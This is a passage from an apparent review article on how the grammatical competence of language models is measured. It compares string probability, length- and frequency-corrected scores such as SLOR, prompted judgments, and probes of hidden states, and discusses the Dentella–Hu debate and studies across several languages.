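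Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings so badly. The table suggests why. The two ungrammatical strings together have only about a thousandth of the four strings' total probability, so a program that sampled from the four in proportion to their probabilities would choose an ungrammatical one about once in 1,000 tries. To write well, a model needs to give little probability to ungrammatical strings as a group, but some of them can still be more probable than some grammatical sentences.

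### Testing three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated. If probability depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical strings would have probabilities close to zero. If it also depends on the message, the ungrammatical version of a likely sentence should be more probable than the ungrammatical version of an unlikely one. They found a strong correlation in both languages, and it generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. This is evidence that the message matters, but it is not much evidence about grammar. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model that used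 only word frequency would also tend to give both a high probability or both a low one.

Hu and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with separate models that convert a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculated how far apart the two sentences' embeddings were. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. This is a rough substitute, because the theory requires comparing the grammatical sentence with whatever the ungrammatical one was meant to be. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify the intended sentence for every item. Embedding distance compares the grammatical sentence with the faulty string itself, and it isn't clear how well these models represent the meaning of faulty strings. Changing one word may also alter the embedding of a short sentence more than that of a long one. The distance would then partly measure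 how much text the two strings share, which could weaken the correlation without any difference in message. A more direct check would be to ask people to correct each ungrammatical sentence and count how often they produce its partner.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the larger the gap in probability within a pair, the more people's acceptability ratings of the two sentences would differ. The English ratings covered 1,883 pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ratings, a data set called HLL, covered 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some of the journal's pairs contained two very different sentences. One matched a grammatical sentence about bruised apples with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs that needed the most edits to turn one sentence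 into the other.

In both languages, the gaps in probability correlated with the gaps in ratings. Hu and colleagues also expected this correlation to weaken as the sentences in a pair became less similar in meaning. It did in English, but they found no clear pattern in the Chinese HLL data. They suggest that the Chinese pairs may vary less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embedding model may be worse. The sample was also small, with at most 213 pairs split into ten groups of about 20.

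The last prediction was that grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences would separate poorly when pooled. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scores Hu and colleagues used, even though the same models order about 80% of minimal pairs correctly. They did not run this test on Chinese because some of the scores require token counts from a very large sample of text.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, have since found a similar gap in other languages, using four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The grammatical sentence had the higher log probability per token in 75% to 86% of Dutch minimal pairs, but the AUC for the same sentences was only 0.58 to 0.63. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 84% of the Dutch pairs right, compared with 75% for the one with 1 billion, but its AUC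 was only slightly higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.58. On a Russian set of individually labeled sentences, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. This is consistent with the theory, because the ungrammatical sentences in a set without pairs may happen to express likelier messages. The theory doesn't explain the Chinese results as well. The models got only 59% to 65% of the Chinese pairs right, so either the pairs were badly matched or the models hadn't learned the contrasts.

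### Scores that correct for length and rare words

If string probability mixes grammar with other influences, one remedy is to remove the influences that are easy to measure. The best-known attempt is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced it in 2012 for another task, and Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin used it to predict acceptability in 2017. Its formula is

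SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / N

where N is the number of tokens and Pᵤ(s) is the probability the sentence would have if each token appeared with its usual frequency, regardless of context.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses the place names France and Tuvalu to explain that a generally rare word should not lower a sentence's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *He is a citizen of France* and *He is a citizen of Tuvalu* each have six tokens, that their log probabilities are −18 and −24, and that the sums of their tokens' log frequencies are −36 and −42. The second sentence's log probability is six lower because *Tuvalu* is rare, but subtracting the summed log frequencies removes this difference. Both sentences have a SLOR of 18 divided by 6, or 3. Dividing by the number of tokens prevents long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens that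 fit their context. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average amount by which context raises each token's log probability above its usual level.

They compared it with four other scores:

| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | log P(s) | Nothing |
| Ratio to a uniform model | log P(s) + N log V, where V is the vocabulary size | Length, by adding the same amount for every token |
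| Ratio to a frequency model | log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s) | Word frequency, and length in part |
| SLOR | (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / N | Word frequency and length |
| Mean log probability | log P(s) / N | Length |

SLOR and mean log probability consistently separated the sentences better than the other measures, so correcting for length helps somewhat. Correcting for word frequency seems to matter less, since mean log probability ignores it and did about as well as SLOR.

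These scores seem to work better for predicting how acceptable people find a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews this work. In the 2017 study, crowdworkers rated ordinary sentences and versions of them machine-translated into another language and back. A neural network that read the sentences word by word reached a correlation of 0.53 with the average ratings. In 2020, BERT and a similar model reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a different score, PenLP, which divides the log probability by ((5 + N) / 6)^0.8, where N is the number of tokens. The divisor grows more slowly than the sentence, from about 2.1 for 10 tokens to 3.1 for 20. In 2026, Jang and colleagues reported correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 for several open models that also process images. They used a different correlation measure, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

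A score can correlate highly with people's ratings without measuring grammar alone. Sentences that describe implausible events get lower ratings from people and lower probabilities from models, so some of the correlation may reflect plausibility rather than grammar.

These scores also cannot remove the whole effect of the message. *The teacher bought the laptop* and *The laptop bought the teacher* have the same words and length, so every correction in the table treats them identically. Any difference that remains comes from what the sentences say. SLOR is more useful for comparing matched sentences that contain different words. For example, *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) uses the difference in SLOR between versions of sentences with *let alone*, so that frequent words do not have an advantage.

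### When the message does not cancel

An example from Hu and colleagues shows how easily comparing a pair of sentences can mislead. They combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges* into eight strings, three of which are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* a higher probability than the grammatical *The moons emerge*, although they differ only in the noun.

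The reason is that *The moon emerge* is one error away from two different sentences, and people write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose, as before, that the message about one moon has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the message about several moons has a probability of 10⁻¹², and an error divides the probability by 1,000. *The moon emerge* then has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, almost all of it from people who meant *The moon emerges*, and is ten times as probable as *The moons emerge*. In this case A is about 10,000 times its usual value, so treating it as constant gives the wrong answer.

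By Hu and colleagues' definition, this is not a meaning-matched pair, because the ungrammatical string is much more likely to be a failed attempt at a different sentence. But they count it among seven minimal pairs in the eight strings. Their definition allows at most five, one for each ungrammatical string, because a string cannot be very likely to come from two different messages. They seem to have counted every pair that is one edit apart, and many benchmark designers choose their pairs the same way.

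The same problem can arise in a benchmark whenever there are two ways to correct a sentence by changing one word. BLiMP's *These casseroles disgusts Kayla* is relatively safe because a correct plural sentence requires changing only *disgusts*, while a correct singular one requires changing both *these* and *casseroles*.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the error rate ε varies much less from message to message than the messages' probabilities do. They mention one likely exception, sentences with three clauses nested inside one another. Sentences with attractors are another likely exception, because errors like *The key to the cabinets are on the table* are common in ordinary text, as Wang and colleagues note. When writers often make a mistake, the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect versions shrinks. A small gap may therefore mean that the mistake is common rather than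 that the model has learned the rule poorly. If writers made a mistake more often than they wrote the correct version, a model that had learned its training text perfectly would fail the pair.

Another difficulty is that no one can measure the probability of a message separately from the probability of its sentence. Because a message includes the choice of construction, each grammatical sentence has its own message, with nearly the same probability as the sentence. The equation for the grammatical sentence is therefore nearly true by definition. The theory makes its real claim about ungrammatical strings, namely that errors are rare and usually leave the sentence close to what the writer meant.

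The theory also assumes that people rate an odd sentence by the one message that seems most likely. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It studies sentences like *More people have been to Russia than I have*, which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean. It found tentative evidence that readers consider several possible messages at once, but could not rule out that each reader settles on one by chance. If readers do consider several, the two sentences in a pair may share their most likely message but differ in the others, so comparing their human ratings would not completely cancel out the effect of the message.

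### What a correct choice is evidence for

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammaticality has a distinctive effect on a sentence's probability. They took 50 sentences like *John was craving a glass of cold water* and changed the last two words in four ways. One version used an ordinary but rarer phrase (*cold beer*), one was ungrammatical (*water cold*), one was odd but possible (*cold tears*), and one made no sense (*cold laptops*). They measured the surprisal of each version in eight models, including Olmo and Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

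Leivada and colleagues reasoned that, if probability tracks grammar, *water cold* should be the most surprising version. In all eight models, the ungrammatical and odd versions were more surprising than the one about beer. But *cold laptops* was more surprising than *water cold* in every model. Seven models showed no reliable difference between *cold tears* and *water cold*, and in the eighth *cold tears* was more surprising. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is not a reliable stand-in for grammaticality. They compare it to a diner's look of disgust, which could equally mean that the dish has too much salt or too much oregano.

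The theory of messages and errors predicts a result like this. *Cold laptops* replaces the message with one that hardly anyone would want to express, while *water cold* keeps the message and adds an error. The equations don't require an error to lower the probability more than an absurd message does. The experiment used only one kind of error, an adjective after its noun, so it doesn't show how other errors would compare. But it does show that a drop in probability alone doesn't mean a sentence is ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues agree, and their defence of minimal pairs depends on the tester already knowing what has changed. If the two sentences express the same message and only one contains a grammatical error, the difference in their probabilities is good evidence about how the model treats that error.

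This also answers part of Katzir's claim. The probability of a single sentence does not separate the likely from the grammatical, but the difference in probability between two well-matched sentences can reflect grammar even when both are very unlikely. Whether it does so in a particular model has to be settled by testing, not by the theory. The theory describes how people produce text, and its predictions apply to any model that has learned the probabilities of text reasonably well. Such a model need not represent grammar as distinct from likelihood. It can choose *The dog is asleep* over *The dog are asleep* just by having learned that *is* follows *dog* more often than *are* does. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, argue that even well-controlled pairs leave it unclear how grammaticality interacts with the other influences on probability,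 so they and Wang and colleagues looked for grammaticality in the models' internal states instead.

Testers can also use the theory to explain away a model's failures. For example, Hu and colleagues suggest that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' loosely matched pairs may have made models look less competent than they are. That may be right, but testers could say the same of almost any pair that a model gets wrong. Unless they check beforehand that both sentences express the same message, they can attribute every failure to a difference in message while still counting every success as evidence of grammatical knowledge.

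## Does the result depend on whether a model is asked, scored or examined from the inside?

To test whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a tester can compare string probabilities, ask the model in words (a prompted judgment), or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. The three methods can give different results for the same model. In the dispute that Vittoria Dentella's group began in 2023, both sides used the same 80 English sentences and some of the same models, but reached opposite conclusions.

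### Asking the model

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on eight phenomena. These included agreement with an attractor, negative polarity items, adverb order, and center embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. Each phenomenon had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which produced 800 answers per model.

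| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 59% | 60% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 56% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, because half the sentences were grammatical. The later GPT-3 accepted nearly every grammatical sentence, but only because it accepted nearly every sentence. All three models answered "yes" to grammatical sentences 11 to 18 percentage points more often than to ungrammatical ones, so their answers contained a little information about grammar.

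The answers were also unstable. When asked about the same sentence ten times, the models gave their less common answer 1.84 times on average. Dentella and colleagues had expected models to be at least as stable as people, since models don't get tired or distracted. However, they ran the models on default settings, which normally means the program picks each word partly at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will then answer "no" about twice in ten tries. The instability shows that the models weren't confident, but it doesn't explain their low accuracy, because counting only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence raised the share of "yes" from 75% to 85% and made the errors on ungrammatical sentences worse.

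Eighty native speakers of English judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. They also improved with repetition, while the models did not.

### Scoring the same sentences

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests both whether it has learned the pattern and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. Many people speak a language fluently without being able to state its rules. Hu and colleagues therefore turned each sentence into a minimal pair and compared string probabilities.

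In seven of the eight phenomena, both GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs. The exception was center embedding, where people also did badly, getting 47% correct. Hu and colleagues then compared the models' scores with the share of people who accepted each sentence. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for the earlier GPT-3 and −0.67 for the later one. This comparison uses more of the human data than right-or-wrong scoring does. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical.

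They also reran the original test, giving the models the instructions that people had seen. People had to press C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models had been free to answer in any words. With the human instructions, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except the earlier GPT-3. Both GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by Dentella and colleagues' own labels.

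The GPT-3 models ordered most of the pairs correctly but could not identify the correct sentences when asked. Removing the later GPT-3's bias left it just as inaccurate, which suggests that the bias resulted from its trouble with the question rather than causing it.

### What a fair comparison requires

Leivada and colleagues objected to Hu and colleagues' comparison because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. The critics also checked the raw answers to the C-or-N question. Hu and colleagues had excluded one reply, about a lesson on the Civil War, because it contained neither letter, and had counted another, about meeting John and Karen, as correct because it ended in a C. If such replies count as errors, people do better than both GPT-3 models. The critics accepted that GPT-4 did better, but pointed out that the test sentences were online by then, so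 newer models could have been trained on them.

They are right about the mismatch, because a high score on pairs doesn't show that a model can do what the participants did. But a tester can make the tasks match, either by having people choose the better sentence in each pair or by giving models the same instructions, answer options and rules for unusable answers as people. Hu and colleagues' rerun comes close to the second method. It supports the 2023 finding for the two GPT-3 models and contradicts it for GPT-4, unless GPT-4 had seen the sentences before.

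The original experiment also had smaller differences that favored the people. Each participant saw the same ten sentences ten times, in random order, and all ten tested one phenomenon. After a few rounds, participants could compare good and bad examples of the same construction, which may be why they improved. The models received sentences from all eight phenomena mixed together. Dentella and colleagues also removed 14 people who failed an attention check, such as accepting *Red is new door the*, but had no equivalent check for the models.

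Most of the remaining disagreement is about which ability matters. Dentella and colleagues asked whether models can judge sentences as people do, while Hu and colleagues asked whether models had learned the patterns that the sentences test. The GPT-3 results fit a "no" to the first question and a fairly strong "yes" to the second. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) argued that size helps but that larger models still do not comprehend language as well as people.

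### Prompts and probabilities in newer models

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy had made a more general case against prompting in 2023. In English, they found that models' answers to questions about grammar often diverged from their string probabilities, and that judging the models by their answers underestimated what they had learned. They tested the models of that time, and later tests have made the finding less clear-cut.

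Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych made the most direct recent comparison of scoring and asking in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, presented in November 2026. They tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. For each pair, they first compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. They then showed the model both sentences, labeled A and B, and asked in Ukrainian which one followed the standard. They asked again with the sentences swapped, and each time compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

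The swap shows whether a model answers by position. Order consistency is the share of pairs where the model picks the same sentence both times. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because it picks a different sentence after the swap, while random answers would give about 50%. Ten of the 19 models scored below 5%. None of the models without instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, reached 20%.

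Babarytskyi and colleagues' scoring method should remove most of such models' preference for one position, because it averages over both orders of the sentences. They nevertheless conclude that the prompted scores measure the strength of this preference, which is true when each question is asked only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favors the answer "A" by 3 in log probability regardless of the sentences, and favors the correct sentence by 0.5. The correct sentence then leads by 3.5 when it is A and trails by 2.5 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, so it is inconsistent, but the average of the two margins is +0.5, which counts as correct because it is positive. A model with only a fixed preference for "A" would average zero and score about 50%. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without instruction tuning scored 85%, with a consistency of only 19%. It had evidently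 picked up which sentence was standard, although this mostly did not show in its single answers.

Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the two methods only in the four models with consistency above 60%. The table also includes a fifth model that narrowly missed this cutoff. All five are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Same sentence chosen in both orders | Correct by probability | Correct when asked |
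|---|---|---|---|
| MamayLM 4B, adapted to Ukrainian | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| Lapa 12B, adapted to Ukrainian | 57% | 89% | 99% |

Of the four models that qualified, only Gemma 3 4B showed a statistically reliable gap, and it was small. So once a model can follow the question, asking it no longer seems to underestimate its ability by much.

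Lapa did much better when asked than when scored by string probability, and the gap has to do with names in direct address. Standard Ukrainian changes the ending of a name in direct address, so *Oleh* becomes *Olezhe* in "Oleh, come in". On average, the 19 models gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15% of the pairs testing this, and Lapa did so in 58%. When asked, Lapa made only about 20 errors on the whole test, so it got at least 93% of the 300 address pairs right. Part of this gap comes from length, because the standard forms are about half a token longer on average. For the version of Lapa without instruction tuning, scoring per token raised accuracy on these pairs from 56% to 95%. The models also made errors on some expressions borrowed from Russian, where they preferred the form that Ukrainians actually write over the one in the reference books, because string probability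 reflects what people write. Asking a model about the standard can avoid both problems.

A tester can also ask a model to rate sentences instead of choosing between them. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 rate 80 sets of related sentences in English and Norwegian on a scale from 1 to 5. This is closer to how linguists collect acceptability judgments, since each sentence gets its own score and the score can be intermediate. However, Johnsen collected no ratings from people and instead compared the models' ratings with expected values of 5 for grammatical sentences and 1 for ungrammatical ones. A model that gives a clumsy but grammatical sentence a 4 is then off by a point, even if most speakers would also give it a 4. The design can show whether models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences,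 but not whether their intermediate ratings resemble human ones.

### Questioning a reasoning model

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They repeated each prompt three times and report that the results closely matched those from their first round.

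One prompt asked o3-mini to assess 16 sentences. The model identified all 11 ungrammatical ones, including island violations such as *Who does Diane wonder whether Cooper likes?* But it also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. The GPT-3 models had mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting ungrammatical sentences. Five sentences are too few to measure how often o3-mini rejects grammatical ones, and one of the three it rejected was *Jimmy expected himself to win Saul*. Murphy and colleagues count this as grammatical because Saul could be a prize, such as a pet or a painting, but a person who saw it without context might well reject it too.

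Other prompts used sentences that mislead people. The model accepted *Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have*, the same kind of illusion as *More people have been to Russia than I have*. It also accepted a center-embedded sentence with a missing verb. In the 2023 experiment, people were right about center embedding only 47% of the time. Murphy and colleagues say they had no human scores for comparison, so these errors don't show a difference between o3-mini and people.

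A few failures are harder to excuse. When asked for an unambiguously ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote a surreal but grammatical one. Most people could write an ungrammatical sentence by listing random words. When asked to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability, the model correctly placed only one of the ten that linguists had described as partly acceptable.

The most criticized prompt told the model to pretend that the invented word *glart* could mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts* was grammatical. The model said yes, but the intended answer was no, because five of the words can form a sentence meaning that aliens pleased by other aliens also please aliens, and the sixth has no role.

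In April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that this standard was unreasonable, though they admitted to picking an unusually odd prompt. Although they are professional linguists, they weren't sure how to answer it themselves, because it was unclear from the prompt whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject does the pleasing or feels pleased. They judged the answers from newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and raised the same uncertainty about the verb.

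This retest is weak evidence. Futrell and Mahowald partly concede this, since they don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts. The string printed in their paper also has five words instead of six, so they may not have asked quite the same question. Still, the retest is a reason not to treat o3-mini's mistake as a limit on language models in general.

They also argue that a model may use one system to answer explicit questions about grammar and another to write ordinary text. If so, a wrong answer about *glarts* is weak evidence about the grammar behind its writing. Likewise, a model that identifies every island violation in a list may be drawing on what linguists have written about islands, in which case its success would not show that it respects them in its own sentences. Lupyan (2025) also criticises sceptics who won't accept language models as good models of language unless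 they conform to generative theory.

### Training a probe

A probe tests a model without asking it a question, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model understands one. As the model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The probe looks for a pattern in those numbers that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

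Wang and colleagues trained their probe without linguists' labels. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from books on Project Gutenberg, an online library, and treated them as grammatical. They then damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring tokens. For example, *Have you been reading Spencer?* became *you reading Spencer Have been?* Because the damage sometimes leaves a sentence grammatical, they used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check a sample. It rated about 94% of the damaged copies unacceptable.

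They fed the sentences to six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and kept the hidden state at the last token, usually the final punctuation mark, since by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then fitted a linear classifier, which computes a score

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as grammatical. Training adjusts w and b until the intact sentences score high and the damaged ones low, without changing the language model. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the data and used the rest to choose the layer that gave the best probe. Middle layers generally worked best.

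They then tested the probes on datasets they had not been trained on. Across the six models, the probes ranked the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% to 88% of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for log probability per token. The difference was larger when sentences were judged individually. The AUC was 0.58 to 0.62 with probability and 0.71 to 0.79 with the probes on BLiMP, and 0.62 to 0.70 with probability and 0.74 to 0.82 with the probes on CoLA.

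The probes also worked on other languages, although Wang and colleagues had trained them only on English. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Measure | Log probability per token | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUC | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Italian | AUC | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Japanese | AUC | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | AUC | 0.57 | 0.60 |
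| Chinese | Pairs ordered correctly | 65% | 69% |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Dutch | Pairs ordered correctly | 84% | 77% |

Probability did better than the probe on the Dutch pairs in all four models tested on other languages, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It also did better on two of BLiMP's twelve phenomena in all six models. For pairs like *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, probability was right 98% or 99% of the time, compared with 90% to 98% for the probe. For ellipsis, it led by 6 to 16 points. A well-matched pair already cancels most of what distorts string probability, so the probe has less to add. The probe's main advantage is with unpaired sentences, which Leivada and colleagues think a model should be able to judge.

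Even an AUC of 0.79, though a clear improvement on string probability, falls well short of a sharp boundary.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probe just detects odd sentences. They used pairs like *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*, which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. String probability did considerably better than the probe on these pairs, as expected if the probe responds mainly to form. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the sentences' probabilities, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and the test. Adding the probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve its results.

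The probe was more accurate than prompting for every model and every test set. In the prompting test, each model saw a few worked examples and was then asked for a yes or no. This comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, since none of the six models had been instruction-tuned, and the smallest answered almost at random.

A probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information that separates the two kinds of sentence, but not that the model uses this information to choose its next word. To test that, a researcher would have to alter the hidden states along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's predictions change.

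### Finding the same signal with a simpler classifier

A trained classifier can also separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by finding a complicated combination of hidden-state numbers that the model itself barely uses. Li and Kim reduced this risk with mass-mean probing, a simpler method that doesn't require adjusting any weights. They averaged the hidden states of a set of grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for a set of ungrammatical ones. This gives a single direction, and the probe classifies a new sentence by which way its hidden state points along it.

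The probe was built from sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested on BLiMP's 67 paradigms in 25 open models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A probe counted as successful on a paradigm if it beat probes built with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 13% of paradigms in the smallest model and 94% in the largest, Qwen3 14B.

When Li and Kim scored pairs, whether the probe or string probability did better depended on model size. String probability was better by up to 13 points in the small models, but as the models got larger, the probe caught up and then led by up to about 7 points. Wang and colleagues' probes had a clearer lead, but Wang's team adjusted weights and chose the best layer, while Li and Kim always used the last layer.

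Li and Kim's main contribution is a set of controls. In one, they reversed the usual link between grammar and probability by building the probe from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probable strings should have failed badly, but accuracy fell by at most about 3 points in any model.

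They also built probes from one paradigm and tested them on others. Measured at the end of the sentence, the probes were about 7 points more accurate on average when both paradigms covered the same phenomenon, but most of their successes carried over to different phenomena. The signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical but not at the word before it, so the models register an error as soon as it occurs.

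The probes separated grammar from meaning less completely. Those built on grammar succeeded in 11% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% on other grammatical contrasts. Li and Kim conclude that the direction reflects both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mostly grammaticality. Their results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that these models, at least those with about a billion parameters or more, contain more information about grammar than can be inferred from string probability.

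### What closed models hide

To calculate a string's probability, a tester needs the model's probability for every token in a sentence the tester supplies. Probes require the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights. OpenAI provided token probabilities for the GPT-3 models, so Hu and colleagues could rescore the sentences from 2023. It later stopped providing them for most of its models, and Hu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 come only from prompts. Babarytskyi and colleagues studied only open models for the same reason, and describe prompting as the only method available for closed models that users reach through an interface.

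Outside researchers therefore can't compute minimal-pair accuracy, SLOR or an AUC based on string probability for such a model, and they can't train a probe on it. They also can't check whether its answers about grammar agree with the probabilities it uses to generate text. An interface that reported probabilities for the model's own replies would show testers how much more probable "yes" was than "no", but not the probability of the sentence being judged.

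Testers can make prompting more reliable by using the same instructions for people and models, asking about each pair in both orders, and repeating each question enough times to estimate how often the model says "yes". These steps reduce the effects of wording, position and random choice, but the test still measures answers to a question. The three 2026 comparisons of methods, by Babarytskyi, Wang, Li and Kim and their colleagues, all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they can't show whether asking and scoring agree in the largest closed models.

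## Can a model pass a grammar test without knowing the grammar?

A good result on a grammar test shows that a model has learned the rule separating the right sentences from the wrong ones only if nothing simpler than the rule would lead to the same choices. Testers usually conclude that the model has learned the rule, whether they compare probabilities, ask questions or train probes. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) illustrates the problem with a borrowed example of two clocks that look identical, although one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other works the same way. The problem arises in practice because a program with almost no knowledge of English can get high marks on some grammar tests.

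### What a success is worth

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, want to use models to test claims about what children need in order to learn a language. If someone claims that children cannot learn a piece of grammar without a particular advantage, the tester trains a model without that advantage and checks whether it learns the grammar anyway. In their example, the advantage is exposure to sentences with three levels of embedding, such as *I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives*. The tester deletes every such sentence from the training text and checks whether the trained model still rejects *live* in place of *lives*.

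If a model succeeds after certain sentences are deleted from its training data, a learner can do without those sentences. This conclusion extends to children as long as the model had no other advantage over them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked something else that children have, such as the experience of seeing and touching the things people talk about. To attribute the failure to the deletion, the tester would need a model with every advantage a child has. It is much easier to build a model with fewer advantages than a child, so Warstadt and Bowman conclude that we can learn more from successes than from failures. They add that even a success doesn't show that people learn what the model learned, since people may be born with knowledge that they could have learned.

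Vázquez Martínez, Heuser, Yang and Kodner replied in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that this reasoning "requires faith in the evaluation". Passing a test proves little if the model could have used a method that no person uses, if the task does not reflect how people acquire language, or if the items do not test sentence structure.

Kodner and colleagues, replying to Steven Piantadosi's claim that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, consider failures more informative than successes. A failure at least shows that a particular model, trained in a particular way, is not a good model of human cognition, though they accept that it reveals little about neural networks in general. They also give examples of networks that found shortcuts. In one test with four-option questions about pictures, models scored 52.9% when they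 saw only the answer options and 65.7% when they also saw the picture and the question. Guessing would score 25%.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Warstadt and Bowman ask whether a learner could pick up a rule from a given input. The model doesn't have to work as a child does to answer that, so the clock example is not an objection to their argument. It would be a problem if the model used shortcuts instead of learning the rule. Failures also depend on the test, as GPT-2's preference for *The moon emerge* over *The moons emerge* showed, so a failure isn't automatically more trustworthy than a success.

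Researchers also struggle to build a model that has no advantage over a child. Since 2023 they have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to get good grammar scores from models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that most of the models they reviewed went through their training text 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

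### Rules that ignore sentence structure

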